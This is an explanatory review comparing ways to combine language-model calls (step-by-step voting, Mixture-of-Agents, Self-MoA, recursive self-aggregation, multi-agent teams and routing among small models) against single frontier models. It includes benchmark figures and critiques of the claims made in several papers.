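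Ordinary replies were wrong about once in a thousand times, but the error rate rose to around 10% for replies longer than about 700 tokens. At step 539,011, for example, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It then counted three legal moves when the strategy should have left exactly one, repeatedly went over the same list, and reached the 2,048-token limit in the middle of its answer. The first two votes used this higher limit to allow this analysis.

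Such replies were too rare to change the average error rate much. They mainly increased collisions, steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been at most one or two collisions in the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more when they accepted long replies and repaired formatting mistakes with software. Strictly rejecting those replies removed many of the collisions. When a reply is badly formatted, the model has often already gone wrong in its reasoning, so repairing the reply can let in a wrong vote.

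Rejection didn't remove every hard step. Most steps were decided after three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with further votes, as the theory predicts, but step 10,241 took eighteen. The wrong replies all mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and proposed the same illegal move, but they disagreed on where to write the moved disk in the new position. Because votes had to match exactly, the wrong votes were split between two answers, which made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

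A single completed run can't confirm the roughly 99% success rate that the formula gives for gpt-4.1-mini at a lead of three. The steady fall in undecided steps is better evidence that the model of voting was about right for this puzzle.

### What the puzzle supplied

The prompt contained the solution method. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. The model therefore only had to apply a two-line rule to a list of numbers a million times, without any planning. Cognizant describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves creative reasoning to later work.

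Someone also had to know how to divide the task into steps. Because each step had exactly one right answer in one required form, the researchers could compare votes by exact match and measure p in advance against known answers. Two good paragraphs of a report, or two working versions of a program, will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judge would be imperfect, which is the same problem that limits repeated sampling.

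A program of a few lines would solve the puzzle instantly, which weakens the claim that many small calls did something no single model can. Meyerson and colleagues accept that such a program exists. They used the puzzle to test how long a chain of model calls can run before an error breaks it, and gave the models no tools. The result is strong on that question. But it isn't an example of voting letting small models do work that would otherwise require a frontier model, since a frontier model with a code editor could solve the puzzle in one call.

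In a smaller experiment in the paper, gpt-4.1-mini chose its own way to break down a task instead of following a supplied method. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, other calls voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were small enough to answer directly. Accuracy rose with the number of votes required, reaching 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on products of two six-digit numbers. However, schools already teach how to break down multiplication. According to the paper, it is unknown whether important open-ended problems also break into steps that a cheap model usually gets right.

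### When the voters share a mistake

Voting on answers doesn't prove that any of them is right. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classifies MAKER's voting as random redundancy, in contrast to checks that establish that each step is correct. Redundancy helps only to the extent that the mistakes are independent.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes the ideal case, in which a group decides between two options by majority and each member is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls if p is below it. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of twenty-five 85% of the time.

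Now suppose the voters share a misconception. On 80% of the questions each voter is right 67.5% of the time. On the other 20%, the misconception applies and each is right only 30% of the time. The average is still 0.8 × 67.5% + 0.2 × 30% = 60%, but the majority behaves differently:

| Voters | Independent, 60% on every question | Shared misconception, 60% on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
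| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 25 | 85% | 78% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

With more voters, the group gets nearly all of the first kind of question right and nearly all of the second kind wrong, so its accuracy can never exceed 80%. With five voters, its accuracy is still close to what the jury theorem predicts, so a developer who tests a small group and extrapolates from the theorem would greatly overestimate the accuracy of a large one.

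In a long chain of steps, one misconception shared across votes can be enough to make the whole task fail. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a step and all its other votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead, k, is three votes, and less than 2% when it is ten. Raising k makes ordinary steps safer but makes failure on this step almost certain. The remedy is either to change the question, for instance by paraphrasing the prompt, or to add voters that don't share the misconception. Meyerson and colleagues suggest both for future work. Votes from one model share all of its training, so the obvious choice is to use several models from different companies.

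### Different models often make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such voters are. They used the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard, with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions on each. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. This happened 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random choice among the wrong options.

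Models agreed on mistakes more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed on mistakes more often, even across companies. According to the paper's regression, two models from different companies with average accuracy on Helm choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. On the other leaderboard, the figure rises only from about 40% to 45%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, uses a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the models' probabilities. According to Kim and colleagues, it also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

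One likely reason is that better models rule out the implausible options, so their remaining mistakes fall on the most tempting one. *ADAGE* (2026), which tested fourteen models on analogies, fits this explanation. When several models missed a question, they tended to choose the same wrong option. In Arabic, the wrong options designed to be closest to the right answer attracted the most errors, and this pattern was stronger for more capable models. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, the errors were spread almost evenly over the three kinds of wrong option.

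Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share a mistake, and this would affect the most accurate models most. The comparison with random choice also fails to account for wrong options that would attract anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to correct for that by using the other models in the test to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are, then measuring agreement beyond that level. The correction helps in finding out whether two models are related, but a shared mistake harms a vote just as much when a misleading question caused it.

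Common training is another explanation. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert advice, Kuai and colleagues (2026) traced similar behaviour in different model families to shared training text, distillation and similar methods of final training. *Three Ceilings* bases its own argument on the assumption that progress removes the mistakes peculiar to one model faster than the mistakes all models share. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions and all of them share a quarter of those mistakes. Perfect voting could then remove 15 points of error. If the next generation is wrong on only 8% but half of those mistakes are shared, voting can remove only 4 points, even though shared errors have fallen from 5% of questions to 4%.

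*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though that range comes from other research on different questions. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable, however, because even two perfect forecasters would give an event the same probability and so miss by the same amount.

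*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. The two best models, Claude and Gemini, had nearly independent errors, with a correlation of 0.12, and the models that shared a pattern of errors were the weaker ones. However, the correlation was measured on only 62 questions, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. The leaderboard data are far larger and deserve more weight on the general trend, although they come from models released before mid-2025. A particular pair of models may still have independent enough errors on one kind of task for a vote to help, but a developer can find out only by measuring their errors on that task.

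## Mixture-of-Agents tested against one model called many times

Mixture-of-Agents can replace a vote when answers are too long or varied to match exactly. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) based the design on the observation that a language model tends to write a better answer when it is given other models' answers, even if those are worse than what it would have written alone.

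### Proposers, aggregator and layers

Proposers write drafts, and an aggregator merges drafts into one answer. The same model can do both jobs. The procedure is:

1. Each proposer answers the user's question without seeing the other answers.
2. Software puts all the answers into one prompt, with the question and an instruction to combine them. The instruction warns that some answers may be biased or wrong and asks for a refined answer, not a copy.
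3. Each model in the next layer receives this prompt and writes a new answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every further layer.
5. In the last layer only the aggregator writes, and its answer goes to the user.

Mixture-of-Agents works through prompts, without further training. The standard version has three layers and uses six open models: Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen1.5-72B, Llama 3 70B, WizardLM 8x22B, Mixtral 8x22B and DBRX, with Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. Together they write 13 answers to each question. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, they process about 55,000 tokens in total, because every model after the first layer also reads six drafts. A cheaper version, MoA-Lite, has two layers and uses Qwen1.5-72B as the aggregator. It writes seven answers and processes about 13,000 tokens.

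### What the score of 65.1% measures

The main result comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions typical of what users ask. A judge model based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 and estimates the probability that the new answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a system that scores 50% is level with the older GPT-4. Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for this.

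| System | Answers written | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Agents, three layers | 13 | 65.1% | 59.8% |
| MoA-Lite, two layers | 7 | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| WizardLM 8x22B | 1 | 51.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 1 | 43.9% | 33.8% |

The open models together beat GPT-4o, then the top model on the leaderboard, by 7.6 points. They also beat the best single model among them by almost 14 points, but without the length correction, WizardLM alone scores higher than the ensemble.

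The judge picks the answer it prefers without checking whether it is correct. Length-controlled win rates do rank models in nearly the same order as human evaluations, with a correlation of 0.98, but a high score can come from training a model to write the kind of answer that judges prefer. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, tuned on preference data, that scores 76.7% with a single answer, 19 points above GPT-4o and well above the ensemble. A win on AlpacaEval is therefore poor evidence that a combination of models has matched a frontier model in ability.

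Wang and colleagues also tested the design on MATH, where an answer is either right or wrong. The best single model, WizardLM, solved 54.4% of the problems, and the best ensemble, with two layers and Llama 3 as the aggregator, solved 58.4%. Weaker models gained far more from the drafts. Mixtral rose from 28.2% to 53.4%, still slightly below WizardLM alone. The MATH comparison doesn't include GPT-4o or a majority vote over the same number of answers, so it supports only the claim that an ensemble beats one attempt by its best member.

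### What contributed to the gain, and what it cost

The win rate was much higher when the aggregator model wrote a new answer than when it only picked the best draft. In one example, for the instruction "How do you become an author?", the judge gave the best of six drafts a 16% chance of beating the reference answer. The aggregator's answer, which combined points from several drafts, had a 33% chance.

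With two layers and Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, increasing the number of proposers from one to six different models raised the win rate from 47.8% to 61.3%. Six drafts from a single model reached only 56.7%, so Wang and colleagues concluded that diversity among models helps.

Another of their tables casts doubt on that conclusion. It gives the win rate when each model in turn is the only proposer:

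| Source of the drafts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| WizardLM 8x22B | 63.8% |
| All six models | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.6% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 56.7% |
| DBRX | 55.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 54.8% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 53.3% |

The 56.7% in the diversity test matches the score for Qwen1.5-110B, so the test probably used that model. The mixture beat five of the six models used alone but lost to WizardLM. Mixing proposers is a good choice unless the developer knows which one is best, in which case it would be better to use that one for every draft.

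MoA-Lite cost about as much per question as GPT-4o at May 2024 prices, and it beat GPT-4 Turbo by about 4 points at less than half the cost. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, however, and the paper's FLOP figures are a proxy for waiting time. They count only the largest model in each layer, on the assumption that the proposers run in parallel, so the ensemble's total inference compute is higher than they suggest. The figure for GPT-4 also relies on a rumoured model size. Users have to wait until the last layer before they see the first word.

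### Six drafts from the best model

Li and colleagues tested the single-model version, which they called Self-MoA. It uses the same prompt and the same number of calls as a two-layer Mixture-of-Agents, but all six drafts come from the strongest model. With WizardLM as the proposer and Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, Self-MoA scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the six-model mixture scored 59.1% in the same experiment. Self-MoA, with seven calls, also matched the original three-layer design, which scored 65.1% with thirteen.

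They then used tests with right and wrong answers and three small models with different strengths: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge (MMLU), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for predicting what short programs do (CRUX), and Qwen2-Math-7B for mathematics (MATH). They tried 13 mixtures of six drafts, with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator.

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
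| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA, same aggregator | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Self-MoA, best model also aggregates | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. Self-MoA did better than the mixtures, but on MATH it beat the specialist's single answer by only 0.2 points, and only when the specialist also merged the drafts. That run used four calls because the mathematics model has a short context and could merge at most three shortened drafts, so the 0.2-point gain may underestimate the method.

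The explanation Li and colleagues give is that different models make the drafts more diverse but usually lower their average quality. To measure this, they ran about 70 combinations of models and sampling temperatures on each test. Quality, q, was the average accuracy of the six proposers. Diversity, d, was the Vendi score, roughly the number of effectively different answers among the six. They fitted a linear formula for the final accuracy t:

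t = α × q + β × d + γ

They rescaled q and d so that α and β give the change in accuracy, in points, for a change of one standard deviation.

| | Effect of quality (α) | Effect of diversity (β) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Diversity among the drafts helps on every test, but less than their quality does, and increasing one usually lowers the other. On CRUX, for example, replacing three of six DeepSeek drafts with drafts from the mathematics model lowers the average draft accuracy from 49.5% to 38.7%. The aggregator recovers part of the loss, but the final score still falls from 50.8% to 47.0%.

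Mixing models can still do better than calling one model many times when the models are about equally good or when nobody knows in advance what kind of question is coming. Li and colleagues combined the three tests into one, without telling the system which test each question came from. Six drafts from DeepSeek, the best model on average, scored 59.7%, while the best mixture of the mathematics and coding models scored 60.0%. The often-quoted average advantage of 3.8 points for Self-MoA comes from a version that uses the right specialist for each test, so much of it is due to routing.

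In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B scored almost the same on MMLU, 66.4% and 66.2%. Combining six Llama drafts raised accuracy to 71.3%, six Qwen drafts to 69.0%, and three of each to 70.7%. The mixture came close to the all-Llama result, and the researchers could hardly have predicted from the models' individual scores that Llama would be the better choice. They also merged 30 Qwen drafts and then added drafts from a second model. Adding Llama drafts raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding drafts from DeepSeek, which was 5 points weaker than Qwen on this test, lowered it by more than 1.5.

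### Repeating the merge: recursive self-aggregation

Self-MoA merges once, and the aggregator can read only as many drafts as fit in its context. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, remove this limit by merging small groups of drafts over and over. Their method, RSA, keeps a population of N solutions, all from one model:

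1. The model writes N solutions to the problem independently.
2. For each place in the next population, software draws K solutions at random from the current one.
3. The model reads the problem and those K solutions and writes an improved solution.
4. Once all N places are full, the new population replaces the old one, and the process repeats until there have been T populations.
5. The software picks one solution at random from the last population.

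No verifier takes part. In most experiments N was 16, K was 4 and T was 10, which makes 160 solutions per problem.

One problem in the paper is to find the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. The model was given four drafts, and its new solution used a point found in only one of them, that even numbers could be ruled out. Since 9! is 2⁷ × 3⁴ × 5 × 7, and a divisor ending in 1 can't be divisible by 2 or 5, only products of 3s and 7s remain. There are ten of these, and three end in 1 (1, 21 and 81), so the answer is 103. The new solution also arranged the ten products in a table that wasn't in any of the drafts.

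Venkatraman and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. They compared the method with a majority vote over 160 answers and with self-refinement, in which the model revises a single solution ten times.

| Test | One answer | Self-refinement | Majority vote | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (mathematics) | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
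| LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming) | 49.6% | 51.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Reasoning Gym, patterns | 42.3% | 49.2% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

RSA won on every benchmark except SuperGPQA, whose multiple-choice answers suit a vote. Its gain over voting is large on HMMT-25 and modest on AIME-25, though each contest has only 30 problems. Both methods write the same number of solutions, but RSA uses more compute because the model reads four earlier solutions before writing each one after the first 16. If all solutions have the same length, RSA processes about 4.6 times as many tokens as voting.

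Venkatraman and colleagues attracted attention by claiming that this small model with RSA "matches and in some cases outperforms" DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (high), OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting, when those models run without RSA. The claim covers their tests of mathematics, programming, general reasoning and knowledge taken together, and doesn't mean that the small model matches the larger ones on each test. It also compares 160 solutions with one, so it doesn't show how the larger models would do with RSA. We can't infer from the parameter count how much training compute RSA replaced, partly because of distillation.

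Coverage within the population stayed about the same from one round to the next on the mathematics tests and fell by 6 to 8% on LiveCodeBench, while the share of correct solutions rose. The loop therefore seems mostly to spread correct reasoning that is already there, and coverage in the first population largely sets the limit on performance, as it does for repeated sampling with a verifier. A larger population raises this limit but needs more rounds, or larger groups, before good solutions spread through it.

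RSA also helped a stronger model, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That is above the score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost. Training also affects how well a model can merge drafts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems made the small model worse at RSA on four of five tests, while training it partly on prompts that contained four drafts made it better than the original on four of five. Some of the benefit of extra inference compute therefore depends on a little more training compute.

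### Teams of agents on longer tasks

In all these tests, a model answers a question in one go. Agents work differently, since they search, use tools and act on what they find over many steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. The models, prompts and tools were the same for the single agent and for four kinds of team:

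- Independent agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their results without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralized team, all agents discuss the task with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also some direct discussion between agents.

To make the comparison fair, the paper let a single agent take more steps than each member of a team, and it reports an average reasoning budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt for every design. But the budget can't have covered all the compute, because hybrid teams averaged 44 turns and a single agent averaged 7, and the single agent achieved five times as much success per token. Teams apparently used extra compute on coordination, which makes their losses stronger evidence against them and their gains weaker evidence for them.

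| Test | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

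Only the financial tasks brought a large gain. There, one agent can read the news while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs took almost no work. The messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

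Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to lose to a single agent once it can solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. This threshold predicted the result correctly in 15 of 16 cases on the two software tests. However, Workbench is an exception, and the statistical support is weak. The 260 results come from only six sets of tasks, and once the researchers allowed for this, the term from which they derived the threshold was no longer significant. Chance can also produce such a pattern, because a single agent that gets lucky on a set of 20 tasks scores too high, which makes the team seem worse by comparison. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) separates this link between a team's gain and the single-agent score it is measured against from a real effect of the model's capability.

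The paper gives an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones. These figures measure the extra work caused by failures of coordination, as estimated from the agents' logs. The number of wrong results rose much less. Over all six tests, a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks and independent teams failed 63.0%, which is 1.2 times as many. It makes sense that independent teams failed more often, since nothing in them stops one agent's mistake from reaching the final result. Their agents overlooked facts they had already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% when an orchestrator checked the work. But independent teams join their results without comparing them, which is a poor way to use parallel attempts, so their failure doesn't count against voting or best-of-n.

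Mixing strong and weak models in a team didn't help much either. Among 13 mixed teams tested on BrowseComp-Plus, the centralized ones scored 12.6 points below teams of only the strong model, while the decentralized ones scored 2 points above, mostly because of their stronger member. All the orchestrators were ordinary models following a prompt. A later section covers an orchestrator that its developer trained for the role.

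### Equal token budgets in 2026

The closest test of the same question is *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). It uses FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and gives every system the same number of thinking tokens. It tests models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families and five team designs, including debate, ensembles and splitting the question into parts. The single agent matched or beat the teams except when the researchers made it hard enough for the model to use its context. This exception fits the argument for teams, because an agent that loses track of a long text can benefit from dividing it up. The paper attributes many reported gains from teams to extra compute and context effects.

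Counting only thinking tokens leaves out what agents read, which can be most of the computation. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* counts the tokens written by all the agents in a system together, and notes that input makes up most of the total when agents talk to users over many turns. It also notes that studies that favor teams seldom match compute at all.

Adding more agents doesn't steadily improve results either. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5-mini alone solved 38 of 89 tasks at least once in three runs. A medium-sized team of agents using the same model solved 47, but a large team solved only 39. Each system succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks it solved, so part of the difference may be luck.

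Results for small models conflict. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently got worse as the number of agents grew, while models with about 70 billion could improve up to a point and then declined, sharply on reasoning tasks. But the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved on all six tests with RSA, and Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models improved on MMLU, so size alone can't explain the failures. RSA and Self-MoA give the model several complete solutions to the same problem, which may be easier for a small model to use than a discussion with other agents.

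## Routing questions among small models

A router runs only one model per question, so it could draw on many specialists for about the inference compute of one. It may also suit small models better than Mixture-of-Agents, since no model has to read and improve another's draft.

### How a router is built

Building and using a router usually takes three steps:

1. The developer gives every component model the same sample questions, with known answers, and records which models got which questions right.
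2. Software learns from this record to predict which model is most likely to answer a new question correctly.
3. When a user asks something, the router makes that prediction and passes the question to the chosen model, whose answer goes to the user.

For step 2, most routers start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest routers find the sample questions closest to the new one and choose the model that did best on them. Others sort the sample questions into clusters beforehand, or train a neural network to predict each model's success. Suppose the sample questions closest to a new question about two trains are about speed and distance, and model A got 82% of them right while model B got 64%. The router picks A, even if B has the better average over all questions.

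Routers vary enormously in size. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods. In the versions it tested, EmbedLLM has about 12 million trainable parameters, while MODEL-SAT has about 14 billion, more than any of the small models it chooses among.

### The perfect-router ceiling

A perfect router would pick a model with the right answer whenever at least one model has it. Its score is coverage measured with one attempt from each of several models instead of many attempts from one model.

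If three models each solve 60% of a test and their successes are independent, all three fail on 0.4³ = 6.4% of the questions, so a perfect router scores 93.6%. If they succeed on the same questions, the router also scores 60%. Real models fall in between because they share many mistakes. For example, three models might all be right on 40% of the questions, all be wrong on 20%, and each have an independent 50% chance on the remaining 40%. Each would still score 60%, but a perfect router would score 40% + 40% × 7/8 = 75%.

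Lucky guesses can push the measured ceiling well above anything a router could reach. If twenty models guess at random on questions with four options, at least one of them is right 99.7% of the time, but no router could predict from the question which one. The gap between a router and the perfect router therefore means more on tests where guessing rarely works. The best single model and a table that assigns one model to each kind of question are also useful baselines.

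### A strong model and a cheap one

Many routers choose between two models. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on people's preferences between answers from different models. For each question, the router estimates the probability that people would prefer the strong model's answer to the weak model's. It sends the question to the strong model if that probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise to the weak one. Raising the threshold saves money at some risk to quality. Ong and colleagues reported that routing cut costs by more than half in some cases without making the answers worse.

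Routing some questions away from a strong model replaces part of its inference compute with cheaper inference compute. It doesn't replace training compute, because the strong model still has to be trained, and the router is meant to preserve its quality.

The combination can still score slightly higher than the strong model alone. Li and colleagues tested RouteLLM on ten sets of questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and the open model Qwen3-235B as the weak one. It averaged 67.7%, compared with 66.0% for GPT-5 alone, and cost $111 instead of $126. Nearly all of the gain came from two sets on which Qwen3-235B did better than GPT-5, one of short factual questions and one of open-ended requests graded by a judge model. The best router they tested, Avengers-Pro, chose among 13 large models and averaged 68.6%. With a different setting, it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost.

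A router can also score lower than a strong model in its own pool. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, offers an automatic router whose pool included GPT-5. The router averaged 49.7% on the nine tests it could be run on, while GPT-5 alone averaged 65.6% on the same tests.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer easy questions itself and to call larger models, including GPT-5, for others. The reward in training was success × (K − λC), where success is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the cost of the calls, K is a fixed bonus and λ sets how much cost matters. Wrong answers therefore earn nothing, and cheaper right answers earn more. Qian and colleagues report large savings at similar rates of success, but note that a single strong model is sometimes simpler and more predictable. They also found it hard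 to get small open models to learn anything more sophisticated than choosing a model. A later section covers Sakana Fugu, whose developer trained an orchestrator to do more than that.

### Ten small models against GPT-4.1

The real test of replacing training compute is a pool with no large model. *The Avengers* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) claimed that ten open models of about 7 billion parameters each could together beat GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's flagship.

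They used 22 small models and 15 sets of questions on mathematics, programming, logic, knowledge and recognizing emotions in dialogue. They set aside 70% of each set for calibration, sorted those questions into 64 clusters by their embeddings, and recorded every model's accuracy in each cluster. To choose the ten models, they gave each one a point for every cluster where it ranked first, half a point for ranking second, a third for ranking third, and so on. This favors models that are very good at something over models that are decent at everything. Each new question goes to the best model for the nearest cluster, which answers ten times, and the most common answer is used.

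| System | Average over 15 tests |
|---|---|
| Best single small model, with voting | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 68.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% |
| Best small model for each test, chosen in hindsight | 69.6% |
| The Avengers | 70.5% |
| Perfect router over the ten models | 83.7% |

The Avengers did better than GPT-4.1 on nine of the 15 tests, and just three of the small models were enough to match GPT-4.1's average. The Avengers also scored almost ten points higher than the best small model, which is strong evidence that routing among specialists can beat every member of the pool. Mixture-of-Agents did much worse with the same ten models, scoring 56.7%, partly because their combined drafts were too long for the small models' context windows.

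The lead over GPT-4.1 is only 1.3 points, and much of the system's performance comes from voting. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system without voting on every subject except programming, where answers are hard to put to a vote. Across the other four subjects, it averaged 67.0% with ten votes and 59.2% with one answer. GPT-4.1 averaged 65.3% on the same subjects without voting. So routing alone left the small models six points behind, and voting put them ahead. Ten answers from a small model still take fairly little compute, but the comparison gives extra attempts only to the small models.

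The ensemble's mathematics results come largely from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which gets the same scores by itself on LiveMathBench and AIME, a competition for school students. DeepSeek trained that model on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model almost a hundred times larger, whereas GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model. Without the three mathematics tests, GPT-4.1 leads the ensemble by 71.0% to 69.8%. Part of the apparent benefit of routing therefore comes from distillation, and the small model's training compute includes some of what DeepSeek used to train the large one.

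GPT-4.1's score on MBPP, a set of Python exercises, is also suspiciously low. It got 57.7%, while the older GPT-4o got 82.6%. On HumanEval, a similar test, GPT-4.1 scored 92.1%, the highest of all. A formatting problem could explain the difference, though the paper doesn't discuss it. If GPT-4.1 had matched GPT-4o on MBPP, its average would have been 70.9%, slightly above the Avengers.

The test questions also resemble the calibration questions very closely, because both are random parts of the same data sets. For MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the router was calibrated on about 890 questions and tested on the other 380. With that many examples, a router can easily learn to send questions worded like MedQA to the medical model. Users' questions don't come from data sets that the developer has already sampled. The ensemble still beat GPT-4.1 when calibrated on 30%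 of the data instead of 70%, but the calibration and test questions still came from the same data sets.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the router on five further data sets, one for each subject, which they used only for evaluation. It averaged 74.4%, compared with 68.0% for the best single small model and about 70% for the next-best router. So the router can apply what it learned to similar tests. However, there is no GPT-4.1 score for these five sets, so the router can be compared with a frontier model only on the kinds of questions used in calibration.

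Routing can also happen in several steps. *HIERROUTER* (Gupta, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses three models with fewer than 4 billion parameters each. The router picks one, adds its reply to the question, and picks again for a fixed number of rounds, so a later model can build on an earlier one's work. Gupta and colleagues report up to 2.4 times the answer quality of individual models. But this compares several calls with one call to a very small model, so it is little evidence of whether the system could match a frontier model.

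### How close real routers come to the ceiling

Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Avengers, later tested five routing methods on a newer pool of 20 models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each. As before, they used 70% of each data set to build the routers and 30% to test them.

| Method | Average over 15 tests |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
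| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers clustering | 71.9% |
| Best model for each test, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| Perfect router | 91.6% |

The best routers scored about four points higher than the best single model, a sixth of the 23.6-point gap between that model and a perfect router. None did as well as a table that assigned one model to each test. The table was made with hindsight, but it chose a model using only the test each question came from. The routers apparently learned little beyond how to distinguish broad subjects, such as mathematics and medicine.

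Going beyond that is difficult because the router has to choose before any model has answered. It would need to predict that the best mathematics model will fail on a given problem and that some weaker model will solve it, which can be almost as hard as solving the problem. On test questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, the Avengers router picked a model that was right 24.6% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random choice. A verifier in best-of-n has an easier task because it can examine the finished answers.

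Better router components didn't help much. When the Avengers method's 7-billion-parameter embedding model was replaced with one of 23 million parameters, its score fell by less than one point. Adding models to the pool raised the highest score that routing could reach, but by less each time, and a small, well-chosen pool could have a higher maximum than a larger random one.

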